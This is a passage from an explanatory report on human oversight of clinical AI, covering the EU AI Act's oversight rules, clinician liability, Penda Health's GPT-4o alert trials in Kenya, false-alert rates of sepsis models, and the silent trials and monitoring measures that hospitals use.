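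*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) presents the law professor Nicholson Price's view that current oversight relies too heavily on a "human in the loop" to review each recommendation and use it safely. The evidence on wrong advice supports this view, at least where software or equipment can make the same checks. But a vasopressor model lacks some of the information that matters at the bedside, so somebody still has to compare its advice with the patient's condition. Van de Sande and colleagues take a middle position. They want the clinical, organisational and technical environment designed to support human judgement, from the purchase of a system to its retirement.

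### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law has made part of this compulsory, though not yet for medical devices. The current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Developers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

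The system must reach the hospital in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

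Article 26 places a matching duty on the hospital. *Beyond Automation* explains that the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles together cover knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene. Neither mentions time, although a court might interpret "support" to include it.

The trial of trained physicians suggests that being aware of automation bias also does little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on developers and not adequately addressing how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. Developers can put a warning in the manual, but only the hospital can change working conditions such as the number of patients assigned to a night doctor.

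The law requires a second check in one field, the use of AI by police or others to identify people remotely, for example by their face. At least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. No such rule applies to a drug dose. The lack of a rule is probably sensible in an emergency, but it leaves second opinions in medicine entirely to developers and hospitals.

Medical devices count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if an outside body has to assess them before sale, and the law firm Taylor Wessing says most devices with AI meet this condition. The rules for high-risk devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the start date. Until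 then, European hospitals have little specific law on human oversight to follow, because the EU's medical device regulation contains no duty comparable to the Act's.

Even the new date may not settle how far the AI Act will apply to medical AI. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device regulation the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the device rules in December.

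### Who is liable when the check fails

Suppose nobody catches the weight of 154 pounds and the patient has a stroke. Somebody typed the weight in the wrong unit, the developer's form accepted it, the hospital had no software to compare it with last week's weight, and the doctor approved a rate of 15.4 micrograms a minute without noticing that the patient was on 7. All of them contributed, but in England a claim would most likely focus on the doctor.

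Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare such a doctor to a heat sink, the part that absorbs unwanted heat from a machine, because the doctor absorbs the liability for a system that other people designed, bought and approved. The authors trace this to the evidence a claimant needs. To win against the doctor, the patient has to show negligence. As Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* explains, the standard, known as the Bolam test, is whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way.

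A claim against the developer is much harder. The patient must identify and prove a defect in software that even experts may not be able to interpret. The relevant law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not seem to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Liability under the Act also depends on the product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count. The doctor's employer normally pays the damages, but only if the doctor is found at fault. A doctor who tries to recover some of the money from the developer faces the same problem of proof, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

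Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, warns in a paper quoted by Mondaq that doctors could face negligence allegations for rejecting advice that turns out to be appropriate, and could also be blamed for following advice that turns out to be wrong. Lawton and colleagues note that choosing a dose before consulting the software avoids this dilemma only when the software agrees. They expect many clinicians to respond by switching the software off.

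Clinicians also see themselves as liable. "I am wholly liable," one told Lawton and colleagues after the mock consultations. The foundation of the Medical Protection Society funded that project, and the society has an interest in limiting doctors' liability. The legal analysis may still be right, but the opposing case deserves consideration too.

The first argument for making one person accountable for a decision is that it protects the patient. Habli and colleagues, who want developers to share the blame, acknowledge that a clinician's accountability guards against complacency and supports the patient's trust. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is answerable for a decision, ask that person to reconsider it and obtain a remedy if it harms them. If four parties share responsibility for a dose, each may assume that another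 checked it. An injured patient would also have to pursue all four, with experts on software as well as medicine. A single decision-maker also suits emergencies such as septic shock, in which somebody has to decide within minutes.

These are good reasons for having one person who decides and can explain the decision, but weaker reasons for making that person's negligence the main route to compensation. Most proposals for reform separate the two. Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians remain liable but share the liability with the people who design, produce and deploy the system. The EU has already revised its product liability rules to deal with some of the problems of software, but the revision does not apply in the United Kingdom.

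Other proposals differ mainly in who would pay. Smith and Fotheringham, two legal scholars whom Lawton and colleagues cite, suggest an insurance pool for clinicians and developers. Patients might be paid sooner, but if every developer paid the same premium, a careless one would have little reason to improve. Abulibdeh and colleagues would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility by task. Developers are responsible for the intended use, the stated limits and the updates. Hospitals are responsible for purchasing, local testing, training, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians are responsible for interpreting the output for their patient.

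Dividing responsibility by task puts pressure on whoever can fix the problem. In the case of the 154 pounds, the developer would answer for a form that accepted the weight without checking it, and the hospital for running the system without comparing new weights with earlier ones. The doctor would still have to explain why an order for more than twice the current rate went through unread.

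## Alerts in routine care: what clinicians notice and act on

A doctor who is not looking for a problem may approve a dangerous order without reading it, and software can raise an alert to try to prevent this. In most experiments on wrong advice, clinicians knew their task was to judge it, but in an ordinary clinic they can leave advice unopened or close it after a glance. The fullest evidence of how clinicians handle such advice in routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, which has used a language model to check its clinicians' work since 2024.

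### A check that runs in the background

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who treats everything from coughs to chest pain. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, removes identifying details from the patient's notes, sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and shows the clinician the model's comments.

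In the first version, clinicians had to click a button, choose a type of feedback and read up to several paragraphs. They used it in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes this to clinicians having to request help, which interrupted their conversation with the patient. A button is also limited as a safeguard because a clinician who has overlooked something has no particular reason to press it.

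The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the model everything entered so far. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
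| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A problem critical to safety | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

A clinician may leave a decision unchanged after acknowledging a red alert. If the clinician changes the entry, the software checks it again. In one of OpenAI's examples, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The software flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

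Much of the design work went into timing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming. In another version, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check, which could produce another red alert about notes the clinician was still writing.

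Penda also defined what deserved a red alert, mainly by putting examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert. Missing details in the patient's history did too at first, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the software, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows the results after the first month.

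| Type of error | Reduction with the software | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the reviewing doctors found treatment errors in about 49% of visits, down from about 57%. That is a useful improvement, but errors were still common.

Clinicians with access to the software left fewer red results unresolved only after Penda actively encouraged them to use it. During the first month, 35% to 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red result, a similar share to that among clinicians without access, for whom the software ran in the background without showing results. Penda then arranged coaching by colleagues, told clinicians how their own rates compared with others', and praised those who used the software well. The share fell to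 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

Clinicians with access also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits with a red result on the first check of at least one part of the notes fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill reported in colonoscopy. Some clinicians may also have learned which phrases avoid alerts, and a hospital that publishes each clinician's rate of unresolved alerts encourages both kinds of learning.

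The reviewing doctors saw only notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The software prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long with the software and 490 without. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately well about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

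Visits with the software also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The software prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, or about 48 extra minutes of visit time, although it also prevented other errors in that time. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the software were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

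An alert can give the right advice and still fail to prevent a death. During the first month, a clinician with access to the software treated an infant who had vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and who died. The software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

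### Harmful advice and unused advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the older version with the button, as clinicians used it between July and September 2024. Reviewing doctors found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits, and rated the concern as major in 37 and minor in 78. The advice reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 visits; clinicians appeared to have adopted it fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patient injured by the advice.

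The model's advice also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, almost twice as many as those in which clinicians followed its harmful advice. More worryingly, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

At least some of clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice can be explained by the effort needed to follow it. When the researchers later audited the cases rated as major concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means reopening a diagnosis, ordering another test or changing a prescription while the patient waits.

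Unused advice was the more common problem. In 362 visits, the model gave helpful guidance about a risk but the clinician kept the risky plan. That is more than five times the number of visits in which harmful advice reached the notes. All these figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The study also had no comparison group without the software.

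Some of the model's mistakes would have given clinicians good reason to distrust it. It expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

### The trial and its two odds ratios

Better notes do not necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this by randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without the traffic-light version. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering an event such as a missed diagnosis. The doctors who judged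 these cases did not know which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the software and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. An odds ratio compares the two groups by dividing failures by non-failures in each:

raw odds ratio = (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

A ratio above 1 means more failures with the software. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the ratio was 0.77, which favours the software.

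The two figures can support opposite conclusions if one group treats more of its patients at clinics where failure is common. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

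At each clinic, patients do better with the software than without it. The combined results make the software look harmful because three quarters of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where failures were common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The mix of clinics differed between the trial's groups because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the software group and 9% of the others, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. Comparing patients within the same clinic is fairer, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the software. The adjustment also accounts for some clinicians having more failures than others whatever software they use.

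The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in failures (13 fewer per 1,000 patients) or a slight increase (1 more per 1,000). The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

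The notes improved again with the software. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. This did not clearly reduce treatment failures, perhaps partly because about 98% of patients avoided them anyway. Errors such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic seldom make anyone return within two weeks. Fourteen patients in the software group and 17 in the other went into hospital or died, too few to rule out a rare harm from the software. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

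### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

During the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a total of 91.8%. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

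That last figure includes both clinicians who followed bad advice and clinicians who disregarded good advice. Agweyu and colleagues published a diagram with the trial that gives the counts for each path, and those counts can be matched to the published totals in only one way.

| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
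| Did not follow | 18 | 214 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, the clinician followed the advice only partly or not at all. The problem in this sample is mainly under-reliance (failing to use good advice), with over-reliance (following bad advice) accounting for at most a small part. Experiments on automation bias give the opposite impression, partly because researchers deliberately include a lot of bad advice.

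The experts may have judged the clinicians too harshly because they worked from records, whereas a clinician may have known that the pharmacy had run out of a drug or that the patient could not pay for a test. "Partly" may also include clinicians who made the one important change and skipped three minor ones. In the earlier study, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who could not keep tablets down, even when the notes explained the reason for the injection.

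The sample also provides little evidence about over-reliance, because it contained only 42 unsafe alerts. Every case began with a red alert, so the review could not show whether clinicians relax when they see a green tick.

Even so, measures that make clinicians more sceptical, such as warnings about the model's errors, could reduce the use of good advice as well as bad. With about 22 sound red alerts for every unsafe one, Penda had reason to encourage clinicians to follow them. A hospital with a vasopressor model could not simply copy this policy, since nobody has shown that such a model's advice is as reliable. It would need to know how often the advice is right before deciding whether to encourage doctors to follow it or to question it.

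### When a doctor sees the same patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes still get good ratings when the rater has also examined the patient. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then independently examined and treated the patient, and afterwards rated both plans without knowing which was which. The ratings cover only the last 491 patients because, before then, a software fault had shown the plans in a fixed order.

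The health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases and had made an error in 0.5%. They changed the prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and no significant improvement after revision. Slightly fewer of the revised plans lacked a necessary medicine, while tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

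The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the doctor's.

| Effect on the plan | Recommendations per patient | Followed per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the doctor's | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
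| Further from the doctor's | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

Health workers were barely more likely to follow advice that agreed with the doctor than advice that did not. They relied too little on good advice and too much on bad advice, so asking them to follow more advice, or less, would have corrected only one of these problems. Some also misapplied good advice. In one case, the model's advice was to confirm that a malaria test was positive before treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

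University doctors who read the notes of 59 selected patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The doctors who had met the same patients saw no significant change. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The university doctors may have understood its long-term risks better, or the treating doctors may have known that the extra care would not help particular patients. Either way, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the large improvements in Penda's notes.

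Penda's software interrupts only for the most serious problems, while the Nigerian health workers got all the comments at once and knew that their plans would not affect treatment. The standard for Penda's red alerts, "safe and appropriate", is also easier to meet than agreement with a doctor who has examined the patient. Agreement with a doctor is an imperfect standard too, since the doctors in Kano ordered no test for most patients who turned out to have anaemia.

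### Counting false alerts

Clinicians may stop reading alerts carefully if most of them turn out to be irrelevant. This is alert fatigue. How many false alerts they see depends on the software's accuracy and on how common the problem is:

false alerts per true alert = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity)

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem for whom the software raises an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without the problem for whom it does not.

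Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used electronic record system. Of 31,951 hospital stays around Boston, 3.3% involved sepsis. The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity was 87.6%. At these rates, 330 of every 10,000 stays would involve sepsis, and the model would raise an alert in 205 of them. It would also raise an alert in 1,199 of the 9,670 stays without sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one.

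The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is about 15% here. It falls as the problem becomes rarer, as does the share of doctors' stops that are justified.

| Prevalence | True alerts per 10,000 stays | False alerts | False per true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 1,116 | 1.8 |
| 3.3% | 205 | 1,199 | 6 |
| 1% | 62 | 1,228 | 20 |

If each patient is counted once, there are six false alerts for each true one, which might be acceptable. At five minutes to check each alert, staff spend 35 minutes for every patient with sepsis whom the software identifies. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and found 24 false alerts for each true one. At five minutes each, staff would spend about two hours to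 find one case.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the same model in four other US health systems. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. To detect 60% of cases, one hospital needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37, so a hospital cannot simply adopt another's threshold.

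An obvious remedy, muting the alert for some hours after it sounds, has drawbacks. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave most of the remaining ones false. A more serious problem is that a false alert in the morning can mute a true one in the afternoon, often for the same patient. Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour pause, the model's ability to separate patients about to develop sepsis from the rest fell almost to chance.

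Korom and colleagues compared the software's final colour with the reviewing doctors' ratings. Penda's red results were right much more often, but errors were also much more common at Penda.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

For treatment, there was less than one false red result for each true one. But about half of all visits contained a treatment error, and a red result only roughly doubled the odds of one. In a clinic where 5% of visits contained an error, the same doubling would give about ten false red results for each true one. A third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment still contained a treatment error (last row), so clinicians should not take a green tick as approval.

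### Signs of fatigue during the day

If alerts tire doctors, software that issues them should help less as a shift goes on. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) looked for this decline in 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, 880 of which used software that marks possible growths on the video (*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*). The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma.

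| Position in the doctor's day | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| First three procedures | 49.9% | 39.4% |
| Later procedures | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The software's benefit of about 10 points in the early procedures disappeared in the later ones. False alerts are a plausible explanation. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* cites a study that found an average of 27.3 false alerts per procedure, most of them caused by the bowel wall. At that rate, a doctor would have seen about 80 by the fourth patient. General tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because detection without the software did not fall in the later procedures.

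This is suggestive evidence from a conference abstract. Huang and colleagues did not measure fatigue or record whether doctors ignored particular alerts, and patients seen later in the day may have differed from those seen earlier. The software may still be useful over a whole day. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites that adopted such software and fell slightly at the others. A hospital could look for signs of fatigue in its own records by comparing early and late procedures.

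### When to interrupt

A passive alert, such as Penda's yellow bell, shows its message only when the clinician opens it. An interruptive alert, such as the red pop-up, blocks work until the clinician responds. In a randomised trial reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a model identified patients for clinicians to consider screening for suicide risk. Clinicians decided to screen about 18 times as often with an interruptive alert as with a passive one. They recorded an assessment in 22% of the visits with interruptive alerts, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

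An interruption can also be brief. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert about treating sinus infections that first ran silently and then began to appear on screen. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% to 30%, though most prescriptions were still not optimal. Other changes may have contributed to the rise, since this was a before-and-after comparison, and the interruptive alert was compared only with no visible alert.

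The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found support from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts. Passive alerts also had good results, but in weaker studies. The review also cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, because many of the alerts were irrelevant. But clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts may also quickly dismiss a relevant one.

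Making an alert harder to dismiss can also delay treatment. The review mentions one alert that came close to blocking the order completely and delayed patients' treatment by a clinically important amount. With sepsis alerts, responding quickly matters as much as noticing the alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study did not assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so the fast responses may have come from better-staffed wards or involved clearer cases.

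*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends that alerts interrupt clinicians in proportion to how critical the problem is. Changing a vasopressor dose from 7 to 55 micrograms a minute justifies a pop-up before the order reaches the pump. A lactate result a few hours old needs only a mark beside the number.

The administrators and clinicians interviewed in that study also disagreed about what counts as success. Administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes. By the administrators' standard, a hospital could keep an alert for years even if every doctor on the ward closed it without reading it.

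## Testing before use, monitoring afterwards and switching off

A hospital can first run a new model silently, without showing its advice to doctors, then use it in one unit, and expand only if both stages go well. Even then, staff have to watch for changes in the model, the patients and the way doctors use the advice, and somebody has to be able to switch the model off.

### The silent trial

During a silent trial, staff compare the model's hidden output with what happened to the patients. Unlike tests on old records, which often use data that researchers have cleaned, a silent trial uses whatever reaches the hospital's computers at the time. It can therefore reveal that lactate results usually arrive too late for the recommendation, or that one ward records weight in a field the model doesn't read. It also establishes normal values, such as the usual share of missing inputs, so the hospital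 can recognise later changes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS system that began with a silent trial. The researchers used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case.

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists suggests using the silent phase to estimate how many missed diagnoses the software could prevent:

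enhanced detection rate = confirmed cases that the report missed and the software flagged ÷ all confirmed cases

If radiologists missed 10 of 200 collapsed lungs and the software flagged 6 of those 10, the rate is 3% (6 of 200). This assumes that radiologists would accept every correct flag and leaves out any mistakes that false flags would cause. A silent trial cannot test either point, because clinicians do not see the flags.

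The trial also can't show whether a vasopressor model's recommended doses are good. If the model recommends 55 micrograms a minute and the doctor gives 10, nobody learns what 55 would have done. The trial can still show how often the model recommends an abrupt change in dose.

Detecting rare failures takes a long trial. Suppose a unit receives 120 recommendations a day and none of the 3,000 it receives over 25 days is dangerous. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which would mean a dangerous recommendation about every eight days. The limit is higher if many of the 3,000 concern the same few patients. Staff can look for rare failures faster by trying to cause them, for example by giving the silent model a test record with the weight in pounds instead of kilograms. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*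 requires researchers to document such stress tests before moving to the next stage.

Few published trials cover all this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians at the site had established. Relatively few discussed how people would use the system. No formal guidelines exist, although Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international project is developing them.

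Testing a model silently also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that the model may produce warnings that staff could have acted on, which complicates consent. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are right. This defence weakens as evidence accumulates, so a hospital should decide in advance how long the trial will last.

### One unit first

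The next stage is to show the advice to a few clinicians, perhaps in one intensive care unit and only when a consultant who knows the model is present. The hospital can now see whether doctors read the advice, how long they take and what they do when it is wrong. It can also find practical problems, as Penda did when its alerts arrived after clinicians had explained the plan to the patient.

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends repeating the audit from the silent phase once clinicians can see the model's output. For a tool that detects collapsed lungs, the audit would check whether emergency doctors now recognise more of them before the radiologist's report arrives. If several units start using the model in random order, the hospital can also compare units that have it with those still waiting, which is fairer than comparing this winter with last summer.

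A limited launch is too small to rule out rare injuries. In 30 days, the unit would see 3,600 recommendations. If 1 in 100 is unsafe and doctors stop 83% of those, as in the London simulation, about six unsafe doses would reach patients, so few that a month without an injury could easily be luck. The first users also tend to be volunteers who are interested in the model and know they are being watched, so they may use it differently from a tired locum at night.

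### What to measure, and who responds

Once the model is in general use, the hospital needs a short list of measures to monitor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams review such measures weekly or monthly, and again after any incident, sudden change or software update. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose five control points: the data, the model's behaviour, the clinician's response, the effect on treatment and services, and harm. They suggest an owner, a trigger and a response for each. The table applies this to a vasopressor model, using invented triggers because Sebin and Karaman Sebin leave the thresholds to each hospital.

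| Measure | Control point | Owner | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Data | Data manager | Twice the share in the silent trial | Find the source; withhold advice that needs the value |
| Abstentions | Model | Developer and hospital's model lead | Rate doubles within a week | Look for new equipment or different patients |
| Calibration | Model | Statistician | Predicted blood pressure is wrong by 5 mm Hg on average | Recalibrate or retrain |
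| Errors by subgroup | Model | Clinical lead | Twice the overall rate in two reviews running | Withhold advice for that group |
| Overrides | Clinician | Intensive care consultant | Rate rises or falls by half | Review accepted and rejected advice |
| Time spent checking | Clinician | Workflow lead | Median under five seconds for large dose changes | Watch the work; change the display or staffing |
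| Doses given | Treatment | Head of the unit | Half as many patients again reach the top dose | Review their records; restrict use |
| Near misses and injuries | Harm | Patient safety officer | Any wrong dose that reaches the pump | Investigate the same day; suspend if it could recur |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin have not validated their scheme in practice, so a hospital that adopts it is running an experiment, though a sensible one. Other guidance is often vaguer. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, reviews widely recommend monitoring but don't specify which measures to choose, when to act or who is accountable. In one group of frameworks it cites, 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after launch.

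Choosing a trigger is partly a statistical problem. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a rise from 3% to 8% in how often the software and the radiologist disagree could prompt a review. If each audit covers 100 cases, that is a rise from 3 disagreements to 8, which chance could easily explain. If each covers 500, the rise is from 15 to 40, which chance is very unlikely to produce. A department may reasonably look into the rise from 3 to 8 anyway, since reading eight cases takes little time, but it should not suspend the software on that evidence alone.

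Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with separate tests for a change in the data and a drop in performance. Frequent testing produces false alarms, which can cause alert fatigue in safety teams. If staff test eight measures every week at the usual 5% level and nothing changes, they can expect about 21 false alarms a year.

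### Why override rates are ambiguous

Overrides are easy to count, but the override rate alone does not show whether doctors are rejecting the unsafe recommendations. Suppose that in each of two units, doctors override 50 of every 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 5%, and 10 of every 1,000 are unsafe. In one unit, the 50 overrides include 9 of the 10 unsafe recommendations. In the other, they include none.

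Changes in how often doctors override the model are also hard to interpret. The rate may fall because the model has improved or because doctors have stopped checking its advice. It may rise because the advice has got worse, doctors have become more careful, or a new consultant prefers to give more fluid.

Telling the two units apart requires reviewing recommendations that doctors accepted. In the careful unit, 1 of the 950 accepted recommendations is unsafe, and a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including it. In the careless unit, 10 of the 950 are unsafe, and the same size sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one. Reviewing mainly the largest dose changes would find problems faster. Measuring how long doctors spend checking each recommendation also helps, although five seconds may be enough for a doctor who had already chosen the same dose.

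A more direct test is to give doctors advice that is known to be wrong, as in the training sessions with simulated patients. The Royal College of Radiologists also recommends that staff practise overriding incorrect results away from real patients. Planting wrong advice among real vasopressor recommendations would be hard to defend, because a doctor who missed the error could kill a patient. Repeating the simulated cases every year would show whether doctors can catch errors when they expect a test, though they probably catch fewer when they don't.

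### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

A model's warnings appear less accurate as staff get better at preventing the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are at risk of septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it with ordinary care. If staff respond quickly and prevent 30 of those 40 cases, only 10 patients go into shock, and the share of warnings that appear correct falls from 40% to 10%.

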